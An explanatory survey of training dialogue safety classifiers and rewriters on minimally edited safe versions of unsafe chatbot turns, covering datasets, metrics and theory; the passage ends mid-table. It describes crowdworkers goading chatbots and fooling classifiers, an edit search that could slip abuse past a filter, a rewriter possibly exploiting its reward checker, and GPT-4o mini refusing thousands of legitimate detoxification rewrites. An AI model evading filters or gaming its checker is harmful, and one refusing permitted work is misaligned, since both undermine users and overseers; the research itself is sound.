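# Data augmentation with safe edits of unsafe dialogue turns for training safety classifiers and generators

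## Why chatbot safety data is expanded with edited examples

Data augmentation enlarges a machine-learning model's training set with altered copies of examples already in it. Chatbot safety researchers use a form of it in which they edit an unsafe chatbot message just enough to make it acceptable, then add the edited version to the training data as a safe example. The unsafe message and its safe version form a pair. Training data enlarged with such oppositely labelled copies is called counterfactually augmented data, because each copy shows what the message would have looked like had it been safe.

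Safe edits of unsafe messages are added to safety datasets because few of the safe messages already there closely resemble an unsafe one. The unsafe messages come from people who provoke chatbots, write insults for pay or argue on Reddit, while many of the safe ones come from other sources. A model can then score well by relying on a message's topic or tone, without learning which words made it harmful.

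### What the two kinds of model learn from

A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or the chatbot, and its context is the earlier turns it answers. A safety classifier is a model that labels a turn safe or unsafe, with or without its context. Training uses turns that people have already labelled and adjusts the model until it gives the right label a high probability. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau et al., 2019) builds its classifier from BERT, a general-purpose language model, by adding one layer that converts BERT's representation of the text into a choice between two labels. A guard model is a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs.

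The generator is the dialogue model that writes the chatbot's replies. Its training examples carry no safety labels. Each consists of a context x and the reply y that somebody actually wrote, and training maximises the probability of that reply one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The training objective does not distinguish kind replies from cruel ones, so if the recorded reply is an insult, training makes the insult more likely. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in practice in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, where they worked with a version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot whose training had begun with 1.5 billion examples from Reddit.

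Deleting unsafe examples from the training data leaves the generator with no example of how to answer a hostile user. Xu and colleagues point out that their models often copied their input, so a model trained without examples of abuse might repeat a user's abuse. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, describe the alternative that researchers had settled on by then, which was to train a classifier, use it to find unsafe replies in the generator's training data, replace them and retrain. They object that labelling is expensive and that the result adapts poorly to unfamiliar situations and deliberate attacks. The procedure also needs replacement replies, and much of the later work on editing is about where to get them.

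### How to count a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 turns, of which 100 are unsafe, with this result:

| | Marked unsafe | Marked safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe turns | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe turns | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged turns that are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe turns that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 73%. It is low whenever either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of safe turns that the classifier flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

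Accuracy is a poor guide when most turns are safe. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 900 of these 1,000 turns correctly but miss every unsafe one. For the same reason, Dinan and colleagues prefer the unsafe class's F1 to an average of both classes' F1 scores weighted by class frequency. On a set of Wikipedia comments that was about 90% safe, their BERT classifier scored 96.7% on the weighted average, against 94.8% for a simpler model. On the unsafe class, it scored 83.4% against 71.4%.

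F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe turns are in the test. If the classifier in the table ran on a service where only 10 turns in 1,000 are unsafe, it would still catch 80% of them, or 8, and wrongly flag 4.4% of the safe turns, or 44. Precision would drop to 15%, which lowers F1, although the classifier had not changed. The false positive rate would stay at 4.4%, and it tracks something users feel directly. Xu and colleagues warn that the conversation suffers when a classifier flags too many safe turns.

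All four measures depend on which safe turns the test includes. A classifier is unlikely to mislabel chat about hobbies as an insult, but a sympathetic reply to someone who has mentioned suicide is much harder to classify. The early datasets had few examples like that.

### The datasets before editing

Dinan and colleagues collected unsafe turns that a classifier would miss. They trained a classifier on the Wikipedia comments, then asked paid online workers (crowdworkers) to write messages that it marked safe but that the workers considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it and repeated the process, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Workers had five chances per session to fool the classifier, and succeeded an average of 4.56 times in the first round and 1.6 times in the third. They did so by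 avoiding profanity and relying on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

Dinan and colleagues took the safe turns from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk in which strangers get to know each other by discussing their interests, and mixed in nine for every unsafe turn. The hard unsafe examples therefore had no equally hard safe counterparts, which may have lowered the classifier's precision. On the Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds had higher recall than the original (86.1% against 81.5%) but much lower precision (71.4% against 85.3%). A comparison classifier, trained on the same number of insults that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier, had a precision of 82.2%. Dinan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the missing safe examples, and other explanations are possible, but a classifier trained on subtle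 unsafe examples without similar safe ones could be expected to flag more safe text as unsafe.

Another 3,000 unsafe turns continued ConvAI2 conversations, so in this set the safe and unsafe turns followed similar contexts. When a partner said they enjoyed reading, one worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is rude only in context. However, nobody wrote a matching safe reply.

The next dataset focused on the chatbot's messages instead of people's. For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with a range of chatbots and try to goad them into saying something unsafe. The worker labelled each chatbot turn as it appeared, and three other people then checked the labels. The full dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 turns; the often-quoted figures of about 5,000 and 70,000 match the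 training portion. About 40% of the turns are unsafe, and the chatbots produced a third of those.

A classifier trained with this material reached an unsafe-class F1 of 80.8% on held-out Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, compared with 61.5% for the best classifier trained without it. The safe turns also match the unsafe ones more closely than in the earlier work, since many come from the same provoked conversations. But the dataset records only what the chatbot actually said, so an unsafe reply has no safe counterpart that responds to the same context in most of the same words. To train a generator with a method they called baked-in safety, Xu and colleagues used a canned change of subject as the safe reply.

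DiaSafety, the third dataset, focuses on a problem that the other two cover only partly. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, call a reply context-sensitive unsafe if it is harmless alone but unsafe as an answer to what came before. Their example is "I think so", which endorses racism when it answers the claim that Black people are all violent. The dataset has about 11,000 pairs of a context and a reply, and every reply had to be judged safe when read alone. Some pairs are safe and some unsafe, in five categories: offending the user, ignoring a risk to the user's health, giving medical advice without the expertise, agreeing with toxic statements, and voicing biased opinions.

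Existing tools were bad at detecting these unsafe replies. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, caught 6.3% of them when it received only the reply. Adding the context raised its recall to 62.3%, a gain that Sun and colleagues attribute to toxic language in the user's turn. Its overall F1 with context was 58.3%, not far above the 50.8% of random guessing. Sun and colleagues' own classifiers, which also had to identify the category, reached an average F1 of 84.0% with context and 70.6% without.

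That 70.6% is higher than one might expect, since the reply alone isn't supposed to reveal whether it is safe. Medical advice explains part of it. In that category the score was 90.9% without context and 94.5% with it, and Sun and colleagues suspect that matching words about medicine and suggestions is nearly enough. An experiment in their appendix shows how that approach can fail. They used a classifier built to recognise medical topics to judge safety in this category, and it flagged harmless replies such as "maybe you should see a doctor" because they were about medicine. A safety classifier could learn to do the same if nearly all the medical talk in its training data were unsafe.

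DiaSafety includes safe replies on sensitive subjects, which is an advance, but it lacks a safe counterpart for each unsafe reply, worded similarly enough that the two can't be told apart by topic. *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared six earlier dialogue safety datasets, including Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and DiaSafety, and found that none supplied safe alternatives to the unsafe turns.

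### Changing two words

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, translated from Chinese, a user says he is going to punch Bill for eating his donut. The chatbot replies "You are a fool" and adds that there is no need to go to war over such a trivial matter. The safe version keeps this sound advice but removes the insult by replacing "a fool" with "too impulsive", which changes only two of the 17 words in the English translation.

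This is a minimal edit, a safe version that changes only what made the turn unsafe. The standard is harder to meet than it looks. "Too impulsive" still criticizes the user, though most people would accept it from a friend. If the editor had written "not very bright", the turn would still have been an insult, only a politer one, but it would have been labeled safe. Such a failed label flip adds a mislabeled example to the training data.

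Other ways of making a chatbot safe replace far more of an unsafe turn than an edit does. Zhang and colleagues compared their edit with a canned reply that asks whether the user would like to talk about cats. Xu and colleagues, who devised that kind of reply, drew its subject at random from 1,087 topics judged safe. They also tried a fixed sentence closer to a refusal, beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". Either reply can replace any unsafe turn, so both take little effort to produce. Their generality also means that a classifier learns very little from them, because a stock phrase differs from an insult in every respect at once.

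An apology is even further from a minimal edit, because it leaves the unsafe turn unchanged. For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) took conversations that ended in an unsafe turn, then had one group of workers object to that turn and another write a civil reply to the objection. The resulting 7,881 conversations teach a chatbot to respond well to criticism, but they don't show what it should have said instead of the unsafe turn.

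In the donut pair, both replies have the same context, the same topic and 15 words in common, so a classifier can separate them only by the words that differ. Training on enough such pairs should teach it to catch the insult without flagging every heated conversation. Minimal edits are also meant to teach a generator to stay on the subject while remaining safe. The edited reply still tells an angry man not to hit anybody, whereas the question about cats ignores him. In some conversations, ignoring the user is itself unsafe. The DiaSafety guidelines count a reply as harmful if it totally ignores a user's extremely negative state of mind, which could include a cheerful change of subject after a mention of suicide.

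Models trained on edited examples may learn to recognize signs of editing instead of differences in safety. Ung and colleagues found a similar problem with their apology data. They also trained their chatbot on small talk to preserve its ordinary conversation. In the original small-talk data, each speaker had a persona, a short description of a character to play, but the apology data had no personas. They suspected that a model would treat a missing persona as a sign that an apology was due, so they trained one with the personas left in the small-talk data to test this. In general conversation, 25% of that model's replies contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those apologies suited the context.

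Editors' habits could mislead a model trained on their edits. If most safe versions in a dataset open with "I understand, but", the phrase is an artefact, a feature linked to the label only because of how the data was made. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Test turns from the same editors would have the same opening, so the shortcut would raise the model's score. Only an out-of-domain test, on turns from a source those editors never touched, would reveal the problem.

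## How people and models write safe versions of unsafe turns

An edited turn has to be safe, and it should also stay close to the original and read naturally. These aims can conflict. If an editor only deletes the rude words, the turn stays close to the original but can become ungrammatical. Writing a new polite sentence avoids that problem, but the result may have nothing in common with the original. Where a dataset falls between these extremes depends a good deal on the editors' instructions.

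### Human editors

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, worked with single sentences, not conversations. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite each of 21,000 toxic sentences from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments, "so that it does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same". Other workers then checked whether the rewrite kept the original meaning and whether it still contained insults or swearing. Writers earned money only if their rewrite passed both checks. They could also say they couldn't rewrite a sentence, but they were paid for that only if somebody else agreed.

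Nobody told the writers to edit minimally, but they averaged only 1.36 changes per sentence, counting a run of adjacent edited words as one change. One writer changed "moron" to "person" in "so why would anyone believe this moron?" Many of the changes were probably deletions, since the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4.

A safe edit works when the harm is in a word that the sentence can do without. In "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" the insult is the message, and Logacheva and colleagues preferred to leave such sentences out. Only 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences got an accepted rewrite, though careless work accounts for some of the losses. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), a later project in five languages, covered only vulgar or profane language from the start and excluded deep insults and hatred. Datasets built this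 way are tidy partly because they omit insults that don't depend on a bad word, the kind workers used to fool Dinan and colleagues' classifier.

Zhang and colleagues set looser requirements for safe alternatives in SafeConv, the Chinese dataset that contains the donut exchange. It has 160,000 prompt-response exchanges from the social network Weibo, 60,000 from a carefully filtered collection and the rest from one with more open abuse. For each exchange, three annotators independently labelled both turns safe or unsafe, marked the words that made a turn unsafe, and wrote a safe alternative to continue the conversation. The alternative had to correct the unsafe behaviour, fit the context and keep the conversation going, which ruled out replies like "Ok". Zhang and colleagues mention no instruction to keep the original wording.

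The results vary accordingly. When someone says he has lost his wallet and the reply is "You are really stupid", the safe alternative is "You are so careless!", which keeps the shape of the sentence and softens the insult. But when someone asks whether there is anything delicious to eat and the reply recommends cockroaches, the alternative simply says that there is plenty of delicious food. In another exchange, the prompt asks whether China's Covid controls are excessive and the reply is "Why not?" The annotator's alternative claims to have no opinion and proposes a different subject, much like the canned replies that SafeConv was supposed to improve on. (The annotators had to treat sensitive topics as unsafe, so the label here reflects a policy that many people outside China would not share.)

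In five of the six SafeConv examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the alternative replaces the whole reply. They chose the six to illustrate kinds of harm, so that proportion may not hold for the dataset. The alternatives are also shorter than the responses on average (14.1 against 28.9), which suggests heavy rewriting, although the second figure includes safe responses. SafeConv is therefore better described as a set of safe versions, some of which are minimal edits.

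To control quality, Zhang and colleagues had five annotation companies label the same 100 exchanges, then hired the one whose labels best matched their own. The company delivered its work in batches of 10,000. A researcher checked 100 exchanges from each batch and returned the whole batch if more than 5% of them contained an error.

Annotators agreed on the safety labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a turn as unsafe if at least one of the three annotators flagged it. This gave them 26,847 unsafe responses, but some of the safe alternatives correct responses that the other two annotators had found acceptable.

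### What SafeConv's models could do

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the data. One of them, the checker, is a safety classifier that reads the prompt and the response together. Its F1 on unsafe responses was 74.6%, compared with 46.4% for a commercial checker from Baidu and 25.8% for random labels. It did worse on the carefully filtered conversations (65.1%), where unsafe replies tend to be less explicit.

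A single annotator scored 81.3% against the merged labels, but this benchmark is hard to interpret. The merging rule counts anything one annotator flags as unsafe, so every annotator should have perfect precision. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 85.3%, so they must have calculated it another way.

The checker's score is not evidence that training on safe versions helps a classifier, because Zhang and colleagues describe training the checker on the labelled prompts and responses. They mention the safe alternatives only as training material for the rewriter.

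The second model, the tagger, marks the words that make a turn unsafe. Its F1 was 56.3%, compared with 76% for a single annotator. Even so, it found most of the words that led the checker to flag responses. When Zhang and colleagues hid the tagger's marked words in 1,988 flagged responses, the checker still flagged 283, compared with 67 when they hid the words that people had marked.

The rewriter takes a prompt and an unsafe response and produces a safe version. It is a small text-to-text model, BART, trained on the annotators' alternatives. To test whether it could make chatbots' replies safe, Zhang and colleagues collected 14,632 prompts that had received apparently toxic replies online and gave them to four Chinese chatbots. The checker identified the unsafe replies, the rewriter rewrote them, and the checker classified the new versions. The table gives the number of unsafe replies, averaged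 over four runs.

| Chatbot | Before rewriting | Rewritten without seeing the prompt | Rewritten with the prompt | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDialGPT-base | 484.0 | 224.5 | 174.5 | 85.0 |
| CDialGPT-large | 439.8 | 213.5 | 176.0 | 89.0 |
| EVA-base | 445.0 | 235.0 | 156.3 | 75.5 |
| EVA-large | 502.8 | 255.5 | 160.5 | 71.5 |

When given the prompt, the rewriter removed between 60% and 68% of the unsafe replies. The last column shows the results after Zhang and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning on 1,284 cases where it had failed. The reward for each new attempt was the checker's probability that the text was safe, minus 0.5, with a small penalty for diverging from the original rewriter. This training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the total reduction in unsafe replies to between 80% and 86%.

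The checker both set the reward and counted the successes, so the rewriter could have improved its score by exploiting the checker's mistakes. Human ratings suggest that most of the gain was real. Five people judged 92.6% of the original replies unsafe, 36.5% of the rewritten ones and 9.7% of those from the further-trained rewriter. The 36.5% is hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues describe the sample as 100 replies that had successfully become safe. If the checker had passed all of them, 36.5% would be a high rate of failed label flips. Zhang and colleagues instead read the figure as roughly matching the checker's own count, which would make sense if the sample also included failures.

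On a five-point scale, raters scored the rewritten replies almost as high as the originals for fluency (3.25 against 3.27) and slightly lower for informativeness (2.75 against 2.85), because the rewriter sometimes just deleted the unsafe part. Sometimes it removed only some of the harm, as when "He is such a stupid person" became "He is such a person", which is still irritating and no longer makes sense. It also sometimes copied the unsafe reply unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training pairs whose two versions shared most of their words. Minimal edits may therefore train a rewriter to copy its input, even though they should help a classifier find the harmful words.

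### Searching for the words behind a verdict

A program can also look for the words to change by using a classifier as its guide. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, treat a safe version as the smallest change that reverses the classifier's verdict. If f is the classifier and x the toxic text, they look for

x′ = argmin c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

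x′ is the text z closest to x that the classifier puts in the other class, where c measures the distance between z and x.

The search starts by estimating how much each word contributed to the classifier's label, for example by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the classifier's output changes. The program then masks the most important word and uses the language model BERT to generate replacements that fit the gap. It keeps the most promising candidates and moves on to the next word until the label changes.

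In one example, the program replaced a swear word with "hell" but also changed "you" to "they", which altered the meaning unnecessarily. To undo such changes, the program identifies which replacements changed the verdict and repeats the search with those words as its targets. The second search kept up to 4.8% more of the original wording, depending on the dataset.

The cost that Bhan and colleagues used is

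c(x, z) = −[p(non-toxic | z) − 0.3 × (1 − s)/2]

where p is the classifier's probability and s measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. To get s, a program converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and compares the lists, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose one edit has a similarity of 0.9 and a 90% probability of being non-toxic. Its cost is −(0.90 − 0.015), or −0.885. A second edit has a similarity of only 0.5 but a probability of 97%, so its cost is −(0.97 − 0.075), or −0.895. The second edit wins, although it has lost much more of the meaning. With these weights, a slightly more confident classifier can outweigh a large change in what the text says.

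Bhan and colleagues compared their method with three others. CondBERT also replaces individual words, but finds them with a simpler classifier that ignores word order. MaRCo finds them by comparing a language model trained on toxic text with one trained on non-toxic text. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while steering it away from toxicity. These are the results on 662 hateful comments from DynaHate, a collection chosen to be hard for classifiers:

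| Method | Judged non-toxic | Similarity in meaning | Similarity in wording | Perplexity relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 1.37 |
| MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 0.70 |
| ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2% | 31.1% | 0.43 |
| Bhan and colleagues | 82.9% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 1.24 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a ratio below 1 means that the model predicts the edit better than the original, a rough sign that it is more fluent. No method is best on every measure. ParaGeDi's edits are the most fluent but keep the least of the original wording. Bhan and colleagues' edits stay closest to the original, but a classifier not used in the search labelled 17% of them as still toxic. Five human raters ranked a small sample by toxicity and placed CondBERT's edits as the least toxic on two of the three datasets. They did not rate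 closeness or fluency.

That 17% points to the main weakness of this route, which is that an edit can reverse a classifier's verdict without making the text safe. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable classifier will pass text that is still toxic, and that someone could deliberately use the same search to get abuse past a filter. The problem gets worse if the edits become training data, because an insult the classifier misses enters the dataset with the label "safe", and training the same classifier on it would reinforce the mistake.

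### Editing with the conversation in view

That search also doesn't use the conversation. In *Transferable Persona-Grounded Dialogues via Grounded Minimal Edits*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built an editor that does, although they wanted to make replies fit a persona, not to make them safe. If the persona is a vegetarian and the reply is "I'm grilling steaks tonight, how about you?", a good edit would replace the steaks and keep the question.

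Pairs of replies before and after editing are expensive to collect, so Wu and colleagues trained their editor without any. They took replies written to fit a known persona and hid the words connected with that persona, along with some of the surrounding words and sometimes whole sentences. They trained a language model, GPT-2, to restore the reply using the remaining words, the persona and the earlier turns. A separate classifier learned which words to hide. To edit a new reply, the system hides the words this classifier picks and fills the gaps to suit a different persona.

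For comparison, Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to edit replies to fit the persona while changing as little as possible and still making sense in the conversation. The workers added an average of 4.9 words and removed 2.6, while the trained editing model added 4.0 and removed 2.5.

Wu and colleagues measured how close each edit was to human edits with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. To measure fit, they used a classifier that gave positive scores to edits that agreed with the persona and negative scores to edits that contradicted it. Unedited replies had the highest BLEU score, 76.4, but the worst fit, −30.5. The trained editor scored 60.3 and +29.9. Another method achieved a better fit, +36.5, but its BLEU score was only 32.0. A closeness score is therefore of little use without a measure of whether the edit achieved its purpose.

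The editor is attractive for safety work mainly because it changed little besides the trait it targeted. When Wu and colleagues applied it to replies from a small version of BlenderBot, the share that displayed the right persona rose from 20.7% to 66.3%, while the share that showed empathy barely changed (29.3% before, 29.0% after). However, the share of grammatically acceptable replies fell from 96.3% to 88.3%.

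Removing the earlier turns of the conversation made surprisingly little difference, lowering BLEU by 0.1 and the fit by 0.6. By contrast, SafeConv's rewriter left between 37 and 95 more unsafe replies per chatbot without the prompt. This is probably because the words left in a reply usually reveal enough about the conversation to add a new persona, but may not show whether the reply is safe, which can depend entirely on the previous turn.

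### Asking a language model for a rewrite

Most of these editors are small models that needed special training. More recent datasets contain rewrites by general-purpose language models. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) repeated the ParaDetox procedure but used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for all three steps. The model rewrote each text, then answered yes or no to whether the meaning had survived and whether the result was still toxic. From 11,905 hateful social media posts, this produced the 8,276 pairs in the ParaDeHate dataset. The model fees came to $3.39, while ParaDetox had cost about $812 for 20,437 human rewrites.

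GPT-4o mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of the posts, and a longer prompt about respectful communication got it to rewrite only 474 of those. About 30% of the posts therefore have no safe version. Yuan and colleagues attribute the refusals to how hateful the posts were, so the dataset is probably missing many of the worst.

The counts also cast doubt on the quality checks. Subtracting the 3,629 remaining refusals from 11,905 leaves exactly 8,276, so the model apparently rejected none of its own rewrites, unless the refusal count includes rewrites that failed a check. Yuan and colleagues tested the model's judgements on the ParaDetox sentences, but only against other software, with no human judging the rewrites. The model agreed moderately with a comparison of embeddings on meaning (kappa 0.55) and better with a toxicity classifier on toxicity (kappa 0.72), though they had set the classifier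 to flag only the most clear-cut cases.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with human editors by training one copy of BART on the human rewrites in ParaDetox and another on GPT-4o mini's rewrites of ParaDetox sentences. A toxicity classifier rated 98% of the output non-toxic for the copy trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites, against 96% for the copy trained on human rewrites. The GPT-4o mini copy's output was also more fluent (91% against 71%), but its similarity in meaning was lower (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable, though the lower similarity is a serious drawback for anyone who wants minimal edits.

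The safety and fluency scores are also less reliable than they look. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same measures on the original hateful posts, the toxicity classifier rated 31% of them non-toxic, so it can't establish that 98% of the rewrites are safe. The fluency measure rated only 47% of the original posts fluent, presumably because it was trained on textbook-style grammar judgements and the posts are full of slang. A rewrite can therefore score higher on fluency just by being more formal, which takes it further from the original.

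In one published example, a writer complained, "I hate people who agree with everything I say", and invited them in slang to put up a fight. In the safe version, the writer finds it "frustrating when people always agree with me" and wishes they would "challenge my thoughts". Another post repeated Donald Trump's claim that the politician Maxine Waters has a low IQ and said he had forgotten to add a string of racist and sexist insults. The safe version states that Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". This rewrite removes the slurs but keeps the remark about her IQ, and it no longer expresses the writer's own view.

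Newer models also tend to rewrite the whole text. El-Haj (2026), in *AraDetox*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produce 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 harmful Arabic posts. The number of word changes was equal to 94% of the original length in the most conservative set of rewrites and reached 123% in others. (Insertions can push the figure above 100%, and some of the changes come from converting posts into a particular dialect, which was part of the task.)

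Embedding similarity nevertheless stayed at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. Such a score doesn't distinguish a minimal edit from a new sentence that makes roughly the same point, so checking for minimal edits also requires counting the changed words. The models may simply have been following El-Haj's instructions to preserve the meaning, target, stance, sentiment and intent. Including sample pairs in the prompt, as *SynthDetoxM* (2025) does for several languages, might show a model how little to change.

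### When the unsafe act is agreement

All these methods struggle when no particular word makes a reply unsafe. In another SafeConv exchange, one person writes, "I don't think your IQ is very high", and another answers, "That's right." The annotators marked this reply as unsafe because it belittles the person who wrote it. A classifier given only the reply would not flag it, so the search for an unsafe word would not start. A classifier also given the prompt might flag the exchange, but could well do so because of the words about IQ, which the first person wrote.

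Softer wording doesn't help either, because "True", "fair enough" and "I suppose so" all accept the insult. An editor that hides the unsafe words would have to hide the whole reply, leaving no text to guide the rewrite. A language model told to preserve the meaning and intent could obey only by agreeing more politely. A ParaDetox worker could correctly report that removing the offence would change the meaning, and the case would drop out of the dataset. SafeConv's annotator wrote "You may have some misunderstandings", which is safe because it no longer agrees.

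Adding "not" can make an unsafe reply safe, but only by reversing its meaning. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the reply to a racist claim is "I think so." Changing it to "I don't think so" makes it safe. But if the user had said that people of every race deserve respect, the safety labels of the two replies would be swapped. A classifier trained on this pair without the context would learn that disagreement is safe.

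## What theory predicts about training on edited pairs

Minimal edits are meant to teach a classifier what separates an unsafe turn from its safe version. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) works out when this succeeds, using a model simple enough to solve with algebra. It divides text features into two kinds. A robust feature, such as an insult, has the same relationship with the safety label wherever the text comes from. A spurious feature's relationship with the label varies by source. For example, medical talk could be mostly unsafe in one dataset and mostly harmless in another. A classifier trained on one dataset cannot distinguish the two kinds, because both predict the label there.

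### A classifier with three features

Suppose a classifier looks at whether a turn contains an insult, whether it agrees to something harmful and whether it is on a suspect topic. Each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the label is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and marks the turn unsafe if the total is positive:

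score = w₁ × insult + w₂ × agreement + w₃ × topic

In the original data the three features always occur together, so each one equals the label. Any three weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly. Least-squares training that starts from zero settles on the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 1/3 for each feature.

An editor now removes the insult from each unsafe turn, changes nothing else and labels the result safe. The edited turns have the features −1, +1 and +1 and the label −1, so the weights have to satisfy two equations:

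w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

−w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = −1

Subtracting the second from the first gives w₁ = 1. The other two weights must then sum to 0, and the smallest-norm choice sets both to 0. The topic no longer affects the score, as intended, but neither does harmful agreement. Before the edits, a polite turn that agrees to something harmful on the suspect topic scored −1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = +1/3, so the classifier flagged it. After the edits, it scores −1 and passes as safe.

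Other kinds of edit lead to other weights:

| What the edit changes, besides the label | Insult | Agreement | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Insult and agreement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Insult only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult and topic | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An edit produces the right classifier only if it keeps the topic and changes both harms. Changing the topic along with the insult makes the classifier rely on the topic more than before. Changing everything, as a canned reply does, teaches the classifier nothing new.

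In the insult-only case, the polite, harmful turn that the classifier misses is the edited turn itself. The editor left the harmful agreement in place and labeled the result safe, so the edit failed to turn an unsafe example into a safe one. One harm is enough to make a turn unsafe, and an editor who followed that rule would not have produced this training data.

Correct labels can change the outcome completely. Suppose that half the unsafe turns contain only an insult and half contain only a harmful agreement, all on the suspect topic, while the safe turns have none of the three features. The editor removes the insults from the first half and doesn't touch the second. If the classifier can also add a constant to its score, exactly one solution fits all the data:

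score = 1 + insult + agreement

The classifier gives the topic a weight of 0 and catches both harms, even though nobody edited a harmful agreement, because the unedited examples were enough to preserve that feature. Real data is noisier, and a harm that rarely appears on its own would have much less influence on the weights.

### The general result

Joshi and He's version allows any number of features. Unsafe and safe turns are equally common, and the robust features x_r and spurious features x_s follow normal distributions centred on yμ_r and yμ_s, where y is the label. The vectors μ_r and μ_s therefore determine how strongly each set of features is associated with the label. An edit adds a vector z to the features and reverses the label. The best edit leaves the spurious features unchanged and shifts the robust ones by −2yμ_r, the difference between the two class centres.

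Once the edited copies are in the training data, every value of a spurious feature occurs equally often with both labels. It no longer predicts anything, and least squares gives the weights

ŵ = [Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0]

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the robust features. These are the weights of a classifier that ignores spurious features altogether.

The argument holds only if the edit changes every robust feature. If it changes only some of them, x_r1, and leaves the others, x_r2, then each value of x_r2 occurs equally often with both labels in the training data, just as the values of spurious features do. The features in x_r2 therefore also get a weight of 0.

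An incomplete edit therefore removes some bad information and some good. To compare the two effects, Joshi and He measured how far a classifier's scores are from the ideal classifier's on test data where the spurious features carry no information. They set the total strength of the robust features, ‖μ_r‖², to 1, and that of the spurious features to the same value. By their calculation, editing does more harm than good if the edited features make up less than about 77% of the robust total.

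That threshold is too high, because the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data. Including it gives an error of (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)), where m is the edited share. The error without any edits is 1/6, so the two errors are equal at m = 1/2. Incomplete edits can still do net harm, but only if they miss more than half of the robust signal.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited features "myopia". They score each classifier by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights, where 1 is a perfect match. If the edited, unedited and spurious features are equally strong, a classifier trained on the original data scores 0.82 and one trained on incomplete edits scores 0.71. An even mixture of the two scores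 0.87, because each has information that the other lacks.

Fan and colleagues used this to design a training method with two extra penalties. One discourages weights that suit only the originals or only the edits. The other discourages differences in how the model represents the two texts in a pair when those differences don't affect the label. On film-review sentiment and a test of logical inference, the method raised average out-of-domain accuracy by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points.

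### What happened with real edits

Joshi and He tested the theory on edits that people had written for other language tasks. One set came from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which introduced this kind of training data. Its task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence says that two children are eating a pizza, "the two children are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the second sentence a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

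Joshi and He sorted the edits into six types and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. This is the accuracy of each classifier on each type of edit, averaged over five runs:

| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
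|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

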